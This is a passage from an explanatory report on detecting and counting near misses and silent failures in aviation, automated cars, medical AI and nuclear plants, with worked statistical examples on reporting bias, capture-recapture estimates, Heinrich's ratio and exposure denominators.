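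The automated radar system sent reviewers 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and they classed none as a near midair collision. Homendy describes their reviews as subjective and largely concerned with whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA's definition of a near midair collision includes a possible collision in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. A separate radar analysis found that helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 came within 500 feet of arriving or departing airplanes 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025. The reviewers' test was therefore probably too narrow, since an encounter can be dangerous even if everyone follows the rules.

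People who worked at the airport had identified the danger without such counts. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided close to where the 2025 accident happened. Controllers in the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 or removing the section beside the airport. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, where pilots should take extra care. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots are for ground movements and that its specification for these charts did not include them.

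The public ASRS database contains another warning. In April 2024, an airline pilot described a TCAS alert on the approach to runway 19, caused by a helicopter about 300 feet below that the controller had not mentioned. The pilot suggested better separation between airliners and the helicopters flying along the river. The accident nine months later involved a different approach but the same general problem.

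#### The findings

NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations on 27 January 2026. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in the probable cause: it placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, did not regularly review routes and data, and did not act on recommendations. The probable cause also includes the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear. Contributing factors included the controllers' workload, the Army's failure to teach its pilots about possible altimeter errors, and the absence of effective data sharing.

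The FAA could have recognised the danger of the route without hindsight. It could have worked out the 75-foot gap from a chart and a descent angle, and its own rules required a review of helicopter charts every year. It could not produce a record of any such review for Washington. The working group had also specifically warned about the spot where the aircraft later collided. Other signs were harder to recognise at the time. An analyst comparing airports by their TCAS records in 2024 would have had little reason to choose this one, and thousands of encounters had ended safely.

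### What reporting needs besides reports

Protection from punishment is probably necessary to get people to report, but the Army's experience suggests it is not enough. Investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in its local units, but the brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. No reason was given. Research on pilots elsewhere suggests that people also stay silent because filing takes effort or they doubt anything will change.

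Controllers in the airport's tower told investigators that they felt comfortable reporting, and they filed about 40 voluntary reports a year. However, a former quality-control specialist said that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she faced retaliation for raising concerns. An outside recipient such as NASA gives staff who face such pressure another way to report.

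Automatic records have to supplement voluntary reports, and analysts need an agreed definition of the events they count. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, which made it hard to compare airports or follow a trend. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition and publish a database of these encounters and their locations. Analysts also have to check what each measure leaves out, because a low count can mean that a sensor was off. Trained people need time for this work. Until shortly before the accident, the Army brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he had only half his time available for flight safety.

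Everyone involved in an event needs to hear about it. A helicopter without TCAS can trigger a resolution advisory in an airliner, and the helicopter's crew may never find out. When one helicopter operator near Washington learned that its aircraft had been triggering advisories, it changed its procedures. This feedback has to come quickly because the other aircraft can be hard to identify later. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory later examined 366 resolution advisories near the airport and could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 cases. The NTSB therefore wants the FAA to notify those involved while the relevant data still exist.

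Finally, a warning has to reach someone who can correct the hazard, and that person should be required to respond. The controllers' working group had good information but no power to move the route. The FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport in March 2025, less than two months after the collision and about twelve years after the near miss that prompted the first proposal.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a smaller case that followed in August 2026. The presidential helicopter's crew must call the same control tower three minutes before taking off with the president on board, so that controllers can stop departures. On 30 July, the helicopter squadron told the tower that radio contact "had been spotty", and they agreed that crews who could not reach the tower would try to relay the message through someone else. On 4 August, both the direct call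 and the relay failed, and an airliner took off while the helicopter was flying nearby.

The FAA preliminarily estimated that the two aircraft stayed 0.82 nautical miles and 700 feet apart. That meets the required minimum, so this may not have been a near miss. The FAA's radio technicians said they had received no report of a problem before that day. After they learned of it, they found that the radio site had no clear line of sight to the helicopter's temporary departure point, and the FAA moved the radios to the top of the control tower.

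## How can a failure be noticed in service when the system does not signal it?

The presidential helicopter's crews knew that their radio contact was poor, and they could tell the tower. A learned component that misses a pedestrian gives no sign of the failure, because its output is the same as for an empty road. To notice the failure, someone has to compare the output with something else, such as a passenger's judgement, the car's own motion, a second sensor or a biopsy result. Dobbe lists four conditions for controlling any system, one of which is that the controller must be able to find out the system's state through feedback, observation and measurement. Each source of comparison misses some failures, and those that all the sources miss stay hidden longest.

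### Reports from people

Users, operators and bystanders can judge whether an output made sense in their situation, something sensors rarely record. A passenger can report that a robotaxi let her out into a cycle lane, and a doctor can explain why an alert was wrong. These reports are easy to collect, but someone has to read them, and many lack the data an engineer needs to reproduce the fault.

People also report only what they notice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* argues that the most serious failures of AI systems in use often look plausible, so users and organisations come to treat them as normal. One of its examples is a system that retrieves documents and cites them for a claim they do not support. It also argues that such failures weaken the people and institutions that would otherwise catch them. If so, complaints may fall because the system has improved or because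 its users have stopped checking. The paper recommends showing users the exact passages behind an answer and asking operators to justify important decisions in their own words. Both measures would give people more chances to notice an error, but they take time, and the paper does not measure how many errors they would reveal.

People independent of both the company and its customers can also notice failures. Under California's new rules, a police officer who sees an automated car break a traffic law can send its manufacturer a notice. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates automated cars there, within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review. These notices can reveal violations that a passenger didn't notice, such as running a red light, but not mistakes that broke no law or that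 no officer saw.

### Takeovers

In a takeover, a person or backup system replaces or overrides the learned component's action. The car can log the takeover automatically, and engineers can use the recording to work out what would have happened without it. Takeovers reveal only the failures that an alert supervisor recognises in time, and putting a trained driver in every car is expensive.

Since 2014, California has required companies testing automated cars to report annual counts of takeovers, which it calls "disengagements". According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), test cars drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to 30 November 2025. The reports exclude testing in other states, testing in simulation, and driving under the permits that companies need for commercial service. The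 DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

Such comparisons mislead. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and each company's software makes 20 dangerous mistakes. The first company tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They do so 200 times and catch 19 of the mistakes. The second tells its drivers to wait until the danger is clear, and they take over 15 times, catching 15 mistakes. The second company's takeover count is about 13 times lower, although its software is no better and its testing is more dangerous. It could lower the count further by choosing easier roads. If investors or regulators reward low counts, they give companies a reason to delay takeovers and test on easier roads.

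The count also depended on how a company read the rule. The old definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered deactivations that followed a detected failure of the technology or that happened because safe operation required the driver to take over. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), however, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the narrower wording would have reported fewer events.

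The DMV at first proposed making these reports monthly and adding the software version and a detailed cause. Companies objected that drivers often take over for discretionary or routine reasons. The DMV agreed and abolished disengagement reporting, on the grounds that it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the approval of the new rules on 28 April 2026. The replacement reports become compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect, so the earliest possible date was 26 August 2026.

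For tests with a driver on board, companies now have to report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a "system failure". The DMV defines this as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated driving system from reliably performing its part of the driving. For tests without a driver, they report immobilisations, in which a car stops and cannot continue by itself. Under draft rules that California DMV (2026) published in January, companies would also report whether the stopped car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another. Reports of several stuck cars could help reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares.

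The DMV is right that a raw count of takeovers is a poor measure of safety, but the replacement may leave out some important failures of learned components. If the vision software misses a man pushing a bicycle and the test driver brakes, the software has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because it is running as its developers trained it. One company might report this as a system failure, while another might treat the takeover as a precaution and report nothing. The draft does require companies to report every system failure that led to a takeover, even if their simulations predict that no crash would have followed.

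### Triggers on motion

A car can also record an event whenever a physical quantity crosses a preset limit. One such quantity is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.

Another is hard braking, which California's new rules require companies to report during testing. An event counts if the automated car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (11 km/h). The road's speed limit must also be at least 35 miles per hour. The DMV originally proposed to cover all public roads. It added the speed-limit condition because collisions from unexpected braking are a greater risk on faster roads, and because it worried that reports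 of harmless manoeuvres would mislead the public. But the change excludes residential streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour, where a child may run out between parked cars.

Each report must give the type of object the system responded to, its distance and the closing speed. The DMV can use the distance and speed to calculate the time to collision. If the report lists no recognised object, the car may have braked for something that was not there. The DMV dropped a proposal to make companies applying to test without a driver also explain the cause of each braking event, because the explanations would have required too much manual work. Automatic triggers require little work because they detect only that a car braked hard, so they do not show whether the braking was justified.

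A braking trigger records a car that reacts late but misses one that does not react at all. If the vision software never detects a pedestrian, the car does not brake for her, so the trigger does not fire. A trigger based on time to collision also fails if it relies on the same software to measure the distance.

A stricter limit saves reviewers time but catches fewer near misses. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 braking manoeuvres a day, of which 10 are near misses. A trigger that catches nine of the 10 and fires on 1% of the ordinary manoeuvres produces about 1,009 recordings, or 112 for each near miss it catches. At five minutes per recording, reviewers need 84 hours to check one day's recordings.

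### Comparing sensors, models and training data

Some cars carry both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. If the lidar detects a person-sized object 30 metres ahead while the camera software reports an empty road, the car can save the recording even if nobody was in danger. A developer can also run a second model that receives the same inputs as the first but controls nothing, and log the cases in which the two disagree. Engineers often call this shadow mode, and they can use it to try a new version on real traffic before it takes control.

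A program can check a car's earlier outputs against its later ones. If the car's software first detects a pedestrian when she is 15 metres away in the middle of the road, she was probably visible a second earlier. The program can search the recording for the frames in which the software should have detected her.

A disagreement does not show which side is right, so a person often has to decide. If both sides make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to log. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as training images without people in bright yellow clothing, both miss the same pedestrian at least once in 200 cases. Two models trained on the same data may therefore catch far fewer of each other's mistakes than their separate scores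 suggest. A different kind of sensor costs more, but it is less likely to fail in the same situations.

Another method is to compare each input with the training data. A program in a car can reduce a camera image to a list of numbers that summarises its content, then measure how far that list is from the lists for the training images. If the distance is large, the car can slow down, request help or save the recording. This method is useful because it works without the correct output, and it works well for detecting broad changes such as a fleet's first snowfall.

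However, unusual inputs often cause no failure, and failures sometimes come from inputs that look familiar. The road worker holding a loose stop sign might pass as ordinary, because the training images contain plenty of people and stop signs. So might a hospital patient whose symptoms resemble those of many earlier patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. According to Koopman and Wagner, one of the basic sources of uncertainty about self-driving cars is that a car may fail to detect that it has left its operating domain when it meets something unforeseen.

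### Later outcomes and random audits

In medicine, the correct answer may arrive weeks after the model's output. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious area on a scan was cancer, which is much better evidence than a second opinion on the same image. But doctors do not biopsy everyone. Suppose a model reads scans from 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. The model flags 480 patients, including 80 of those with cancer, and doctors biopsy only those 480. The results reveal the 400 false alarms but none of the 20 missed cancers. Doctors find those only when the patients develop symptoms or return for another scan, perhaps at a different hospital.

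The hospital therefore has to follow the patients whom the model did not flag, and link their records over months or years. By then, the developer may have replaced the version of the model that read the scans. Treatment can also change the outcome, so if a doctor acts on a sepsis warning and early antibiotics stop the infection, the warning may look like a false alarm in the records. Still, later outcomes can reveal much that nobody noticed at the time, as they did in the Michigan team's study of Epic's first sepsis model.

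Random audits are the only channel that deliberately checks outputs nobody has found suspicious. Reviewers draw a random sample of all the system's outputs and check each one against independent evidence. If they examine 1,000 of a million outputs and find five wrong, the best estimate is 5,000 wrong outputs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1,600 to 11,600. The other channels don't give an unbiased estimate of the total, because each picks up only certain kinds of events.

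Rare failures still take as many random checks to find in service as they would in testing before release. Developers can reduce this number by sampling more heavily where they expect failures, for instance at night, and giving those cases less weight in the final estimate. Reviewers also need to form their own judgement before they look at the model's output, or they may accept the same plausible mistakes as its users.

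### Safety performance indicators

Once events start to arrive, the developer has to decide how many are too many. Koopman and Wagner recommend safety performance indicators, following ANSI/UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a limit, and tests a particular claim in the system's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

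Lagging indicators, such as injuries per million miles, measure harm after it has happened, while leading indicators give warning beforehand. Koopman and Wagner want developers to use both, because relying on lagging indicators alone could mean waiting for several fatal crashes. Near-miss reports can supply leading indicators. Koopman and Wagner also suggest tracking how many failures end safely, for example through the ratio of near misses in road testing to crashes that the test driver prevented.

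A carmaker worried about pedestrians at night might write an indicator like this one. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On unlit roads, at up to 50 km/h, the car detects people in its path early enough to stop without hard braking. |
| Measure | Number of times that the car has not started to brake two seconds before it would reach a person in its path, per 100,000 miles on such roads |
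| Limit | One per 100,000 miles |
| Action | Switch off automated driving on unlit roads, review the recordings, and restore it only after a correction has passed its tests. |

At 50 km/h, two seconds gives the car about 28 metres, enough to stop by braking at 3.5 metres per second squared. This deceleration is well below California's threshold for hard braking, so the indicator can give a warning before any braking trigger fires.

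The carmaker also has to allow for chance. If its fleet drives a million miles a month on such roads and the true rate is at the limit, it should expect about 10 events. Chance alone would produce 16 or more in about 5% of months. The company should decide in advance which monthly total will lead to action, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad month afterwards.

How people are detected matters even more. If the car's own vision software determines whether a person was in the path, the measure leaves out everyone the software missed, so software that misses more people could produce better figures. The company would need to count people another way, such as with lidar or by having reviewers label a random sample of recordings.

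### What to record

None of these methods helps much if the evidence is gone by the time someone looks for it. Engineers need the input to run the case again, and the output to know what the system did. They need the exact version of the model, because a newer version may not repeat the failure. They also need the context, such as the weather, the car's speed, what the screen showed the driver and what the driver did.

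A car's sensors produce too much data to keep it all, so the car can store the latest stretch and overwrite it unless a trigger fires. When one does, the car saves the event and the period before it. If the car saves recordings only when a trigger fires, auditors can't check a random sample of its driving, because the rest has been overwritten. The car should therefore also save some periods at random.

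California's draft rules give an idea of what an investigator needs. After a system failure, the DMV may ask for technical information from up to 30 seconds before the event, including:

- the distance and relative speed of objects in the car's path
- the car's own speed and acceleration
- the braking and steering commands that the automated system issued
- camera footage showing which objects the system was tracking.

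By contrast, the routine monthly report on system failures requires only the date and time, the location, and a description of the cause. The DMV had proposed including the software version in expanded disengagement reports, but it abandoned those reports. Because companies often update cars in stages, if 10 failures occur in the month after an update, the DMV cannot tell from the monthly reports alone whether the new version or the old one was responsible.

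Language models and agents need a longer record because their behaviour depends on more than the user's last message. To reproduce an answer, an engineer may also need the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, any documents the system retrieved and anything it stored from previous sessions. For agents, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends recording every executed action, along with the evidence the agent used, any signs of uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised the action. Recording the rule would help investigators distinguish a model's error in proposing a harmful action from a permission check's failure to stop it.

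Privacy limits how much of this data a company should keep. Street footage shows faces, number plates and people's homes, and conversations with a chatbot can include details of an illness. Even the DMV's short reports give the time and the latitude and longitude to four decimal places, or about 11 metres. A company can blur faces and delete locations, but a blurred face no longer shows whether a pedestrian was looking at the car, and without locations nobody can see that 10 failures happened at the same junction. If records are deleted early, a scan may be gone before the biopsy result arrives.

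A reasonable compromise is to delete most recordings quickly and keep those from triggers and random samples for longer, with access restricted to investigators. Replacing names with random codes also helps, if someone keeps the key separately. Without the key, nobody can tell whether a user's complaint and an automatic recording describe the same event.

### Estimating the failures that nobody found

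Matching records in this way gives an estimate of how many failures no channel found. Suppose that, over the same period, users report 60 failures, an automatic monitor finds 40, and 12 failures appear in both lists. Together, the two channels have found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different failures.

The monitor found 12 of the 60 failures that users reported, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all failures, then the 40 failures it found imply a total of about 200, and the monitor and the user reports both missed about 112. If one channel finds *a* events, a second finds *b* and both find *m*, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

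The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. If the lists had shared eight failures instead of 12, the estimated total would have been 300, and with 16 it would have been 150. The estimate also depends on everyone using the same definition of a failure and matching records correctly. If analysts fail to recognise that two records describe one event, they will undercount the overlap and the estimate will be too high.

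The method can also underestimate the number of failures, which is more dangerous. It assumes that a failure that escapes one channel is no more likely than any other to escape the second. Suppose there were really 400 failures, 200 in ordinary conditions and 200 of a kind that neither users nor the monitor could detect. Users find 30% of the ordinary failures and the monitor finds 20%, independently of each other. The two lists then contain 60 and 40 failures with 12 in common, as before, so nobody could tell from them that the other 200 failures exist. The estimate is still 200, which implies 112 unseen failures, but the true number is 312.

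A milder version of this problem is likely whenever both channels find dramatic failures more easily than subtle ones. The dramatic failures appear in both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate can also be too high, if one channel prevents the other from detecting a failure. For instance, a driver who takes over early may stop the car before it brakes hard enough to set off a trigger, so the event appears only among the takeovers.

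Even the basic calculation is impossible for the helicopters near Washington, because the pilots' reports and the radar records cover different periods and their overlap is unknown.

A random audit can serve as one of the two channels. Because reviewers choose cases at random, a failure that users overlooked is as likely to enter the sample as one they reported. If the reviewers can recognise both kinds, this removes the main source of bias. But they need evidence that does not come from the model or its users, such as a lidar recording or a later biopsy, or they will miss the same failures.

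## What can a count of near misses say about the risk of an accident?

Analysts could not predict how many people a system will injure from the number of near misses alone, even if they could estimate how many nobody found. They also need to know how often near misses of the same kind become accidents. For decades, many safety managers took this rate from a rule of thumb that Herbert Heinrich published in 1931.

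### Heinrich's ratio

Heinrich studied the cost of industrial accidents. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he worked with about 1,500 organisations and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Later writers inferred that this ratio is roughly constant and that minor and major accidents have similar causes. If both were true, a company that halved its minor accidents could expect to halve its deaths.

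Heinrich's 300 no-injury accidents don't quite match the definition of near misses used here, because he counted only those that damaged plant, equipment or materials. His definition includes a crane load that crushes an empty truck but not one that lands harmlessly beside a worker. Nobody can check his figures because the original data are not available. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that the safety writer Fred Manuele questioned the ratio, noting that Heinrich changed it in later editions of his book without explanation.

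Preventing minor accidents also doesn't necessarily prevent deaths. Suppose most minor accidents on a building site are cuts from hand tools, and all the deaths are falls from roofs. Gloves would greatly reduce the minor accidents without preventing any falls. The ratio itself depends on what people write down, since a site that records every dropped spanner will show many more minor incidents per death than one that doesn't.

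Yorio and Moore (2018) tested the idea on 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012 in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. They asked whether a mine with more events of a given kind in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death in the following year.

| Additional event in the previous year | Odds of a fatal year | Odds after allowing for other events and hours worked |
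|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.6 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | No significant effect |
| Injury needing treatment, without lost or restricted days | × 1.19 | No significant effect |
| Reportable event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Much of the effect in the middle column probably comes from mine size, because a mine with more workers has more of every kind of event. But a small effect of near misses remains after allowing for size. If each additional near miss raises the odds of a death the following year by 2%, ten would raise them by about 22%.

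The near misses in Yorio and Moore's study were serious events that US mines must report, such as unplanned roof falls, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes and workers trapped for half an hour. The study therefore supports treating well-defined, dangerous near misses as a warning, but it gives no reason to count every slip. It also doesn't support a fixed ratio. Injuries without lost days predicted deaths better than injuries with lost days, the opposite of what Heinrich's triangle implies. A clearer gradient appeared when Yorio and Moore grouped mines by total days lost, but they chose the group boundaries after trying several options.

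### From near misses to accidents

Analysts can do without a universal ratio if they estimate a separate probability for each kind of near miss:

accident rate = near-miss rate × probability that a near miss of that kind becomes an accident

Suppose a fleet of automated cars has 40 reported near misses and no accidents in 2 million miles, which is one reported near miss every 50,000 miles. If between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 such events would end in an accident, we should expect one accident every 5 million to 50 million miles. If people reported only half the near misses, there were 80, and the expected distance between accidents falls to between 2.5 million and 25 million miles.

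Without the near misses, the 3/n bound would show only that accidents are rarer than about one every 670,000 miles, with 95% confidence. The near-miss calculation gives 5 million miles even in its pessimistic case, but the improvement comes entirely from the assumed probability that a near miss becomes an accident. Forty near misses without an accident show only that this probability is below about 3 in 40, and multiplying that by the near-miss rate gives one accident every 670,000 miles again. To improve on that bound, the company needs evidence about the probability from another source.

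A risk estimate also has to separate mild near misses from severe ones. Suppose 38 of the 40 near misses each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident and the other two each had a 1 in 20 chance. The expected number of accidents over the 2 million miles is 38/1,000 + 2/20 = 0.138, and the two severe events account for 72% of it. If engineers prevented 20 of the mild events, the count would halve, but the expected number of accidents would fall by only 14%.

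The probability also depends on which barriers are in place. If a test driver braked in time in all 40 cases, a low probability may be reasonable while that driver is in the car, but it would be far too low for the same software in a car without a driver. The formula leaves out any kind of accident that has not yet produced a near miss.

### Calculating the probability from a model of the system

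The direct way to estimate the probability that a near miss becomes an accident is to divide past accidents by past near misses, but this requires some accidents to have happened. Near Washington, radar recorded 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airplanes over 39 months, and a helicopter and an airplane collided the following month. One accident is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 3,400 per encounter. This range probably overstates the risk, because investigators examined the airport only after the crash.

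The nuclear industry has the same problem, because accidents that damage a reactor's core are very rare. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore uses a model of the plant to calculate the probability of core damage, a method called accident precursor analysis. A review committee recommended closer study of accident precursors in 1978, and the NRC set up a programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

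The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the agency estimates the chance that an event at a nuclear power plant would have gone on to damage the reactor core. Plants report failures and unplanned shutdowns, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports using fixed criteria. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the particular plant, which includes the combinations of failures that would damage its core and the probability of each failure. They change the model to match what failed in the event and recalculate. The result is called the conditional core damage probability.

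In a simplified example with invented numbers, a nuclear plant loses outside power and has two emergency generators. Each generator has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and staff have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 25,000. If one generator was already broken when the power went out, the chance is 1 in 500. Both events may end with power restored and nobody hurt, but core damage was 50 times as likely in the second.

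The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls an event a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least 1 in 1 million, and a significant precursor if the probability is at least 1 in 1,000. The threshold for a precursor is higher for some shutdowns. In 1994, operators at the Wolf Creek plant simultaneously carried out two operations that they should have done separately, and 9,200 gallons of coolant drained from the reactor system into a tank. They recognised the mistake immediately and closed a valve. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 3 in 1,000.

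The programme also covers faults that staff discover before anything happens, which are hazards rather than near misses. Analysts calculate how much such faults increased the chance of core damage while they lasted. The faults at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, which included cracked nozzles and damage to the top of the reactor vessel, increased that chance by 6 in 1,000.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers a typical recent year, in which plants submitted 165 reports and 24 passed the initial screening. Nine of those were precursors, and an inspection identified a tenth. Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, but two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total calculated risk. A simple count gives each of those two the same weight as any of the other 72.

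The NRC found no significant trend over the decade in the number of precursors or their combined risk. It takes the lack of a significant increase as evidence that plants and regulators are managing risk effectively. The evidence is weak for combined risk, because two events account for most of the total, so even a real change would be hard to detect.

A carmaker could use the same method on the recording of a driver braking for a man with a bicycle. If the driver would have been looking away one time in 20, and a separate emergency braking system would then have failed one time in five, the probability of a collision was 1 in 100. But both numbers are much harder to justify than the failure rate of a pump. If the emergency system uses the same camera, it may fail in nearly every scene where the main software fails, which would bring the probability close to 1 in 20.

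### Extrapolating from how close the near misses came

Traffic engineers can estimate crash frequency from near misses without a model of the barriers or any crash records. They start with the time to collision in each traffic conflict, their term for an encounter in which road users come dangerously close. Using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, they fit a curve to the closest conflicts and extend it to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes this method and cites earlier studies in which it predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models.

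Suppose engineers keep every conflict with a time to collision below a threshold of *u* seconds. They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution to how far below the threshold each conflict fell. It has a scale *σ*, which describes how widely the values spread, and a shape *ξ*, which describes how quickly extreme values become rare. The estimated chance that a conflict becomes a crash is

(1 + *ξu*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

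or e^(−*u*/*σ*) when *ξ* is zero. Multiplying this chance by the number of conflicts expected in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

The answer is very sensitive to the shape. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3 seconds, small changes in *ξ* have these effects:

| Shape *ξ* | Chance that a conflict becomes a crash |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 |
| 0 | 1 in 148 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 |
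| −0.2 | 0 |

With 40 conflicts, the 95% margin of error for a shape near zero is about ±0.3, wide enough to cover the whole table. With 400, it is about ±0.1, which still leaves the estimate uncertain by a factor of almost 20. The method therefore suits busy junctions and large fleets, where measurements are plentiful. A company with a few dozen recordings would learn very little from it.

Extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded conflicts. This is reasonable when one driver brakes a little late behind another, but doubtful when a car's vision software never detects a pedestrian, because the car then drives on without braking. Even a thousand conflicts in which the car detected the other road user and reacted provide little evidence about cases where it fails to detect someone. Engineers who use this method on automated cars should therefore analyse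 missed detections separately.

### More reports or more danger?

Even with a good estimate of the probability, a change in the number of reports is hard to interpret. The number depends on how much people use the system, how often it fails dangerously, how often someone notices and how often that person reports it. Suppose that in one year use doubles, dangerous failures per use fall by a quarter, and the share of noticed failures that people report rises from 30% to 40%. The number of reports doubles, although the system has become safer.

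*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives three possible explanations for a doubling in a year of the harms reported to AI incident databases: systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or companies may have doubled their use of AI. Each explanation calls for a different policy, and the counts alone can't distinguish between them.

Sometimes researchers can measure the share of events that people report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. An analyst can then estimate the total number of collisions by dividing the number reported by 0.91. But few near misses involving AI leave the kind of physical evidence that a bird strike often leaves on an aircraft.

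#### Airlines with more incidents did not have more deaths

Aviation has some of the best incident data of any industry, but the data give little support for ranking airlines by their incidents. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) covers major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. For each airline, it compares the rate of non-fatal events with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. It weights each crash by the share of passengers killed, so a crash that killed a fifth of them counts as 0.2.

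Airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have slightly lower death rates. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with death risk was −0.10 for incidents, which in US aviation are less serious than accidents, −0.29 for non-fatal accidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. The long-term trend was similar. Major US airlines reported about twice as many incidents and accidents per flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, while their passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

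*Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) compares years instead of airlines and finds a correlation of −0.18 between accidents per million departures and the death risk per flight from 1987 to 2006. Barnett also says a non-fatal accident can be reassuring, as when an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude in 1983 and its pilots landed on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba with only minor injuries.

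These correlations are all small, so they don't show that incidents make airlines safer. If the comparison covered ten airlines, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. The death rates also depended largely on chance. USAir's was about five times that of the other long-established national airlines in 1987–1996, but about a fifth of theirs in the previous decade. Barnett and Wang found no significant evidence that any of these airlines was less safe than the others. When real differences in risk are that small, no count of incidents could predict them well.

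The results for mines may look different because risk probably varied far more among the thousands of mines than among large airlines under the same regulator. The near misses at mines were also of a few serious kinds, whereas airline incidents included many that had little to do with fatal crashes. Barnett and Wang still want safety staff to learn from every incident, but they object to using the totals to measure how safe an airline is.

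### Missing exposure data

To turn a count into a rate, analysts need to know the exposure, which is the amount of use in which an event could have occurred. Santoro regards automated vehicles as the one area of AI where this figure is largely available, because companies and regulators can count miles. In hiring, surveys show that almost all of the largest US companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many decisions AI has influenced. Deepfakes have no agreed unit of exposure. Possible units include the number of files made and the number of people who saw them.

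Hospitals keep better records but have several possible denominators. Suppose a hospital records 12 near misses involving an AI model in a year in which the model:

- produced 600,000 outputs, most of which no doctor looked at
- gave 20,000 recommendations to which a doctor responded
- was active during 4,000 patients' stays.

The near-miss rate is 2 per 100,000 outputs, 6 per 10,000 recommendations or 3 per 1,000 hospital stays, depending on the denominator. A developer can lower the rate per output by having the system produce outputs more often, even if it becomes no safer. Epic's sepsis model calculated a new score every 15 minutes. If it had done so every five minutes and the number of near misses had stayed the same, the rate per output would have been a third as high.

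The rate per recommendation is probably the most useful for judging the model's influence on care, but Santoro notes that most hospital record systems do not log these decisions separately. He also wants hospitals to calculate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide a high rate in one group. Even an accurate rate would not show that the AI caused the harm. Showing that would require comparing these patients with similar ones whose doctors did not use it.

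Miles are not a perfect measure for cars either. Koopman and Wagner warn that a company can accumulate "easy" miles that don't cover the risky parts of the operating domain. Barnett rejects hours and miles as measures for airlines because risk depends far more on each take-off and landing than on the distance between them. Of 15 US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency began. For a car that has trouble detecting pedestrians, the number of pedestrians it passes at night would be a better denominator than miles.

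### Evidence from an earlier version of the model

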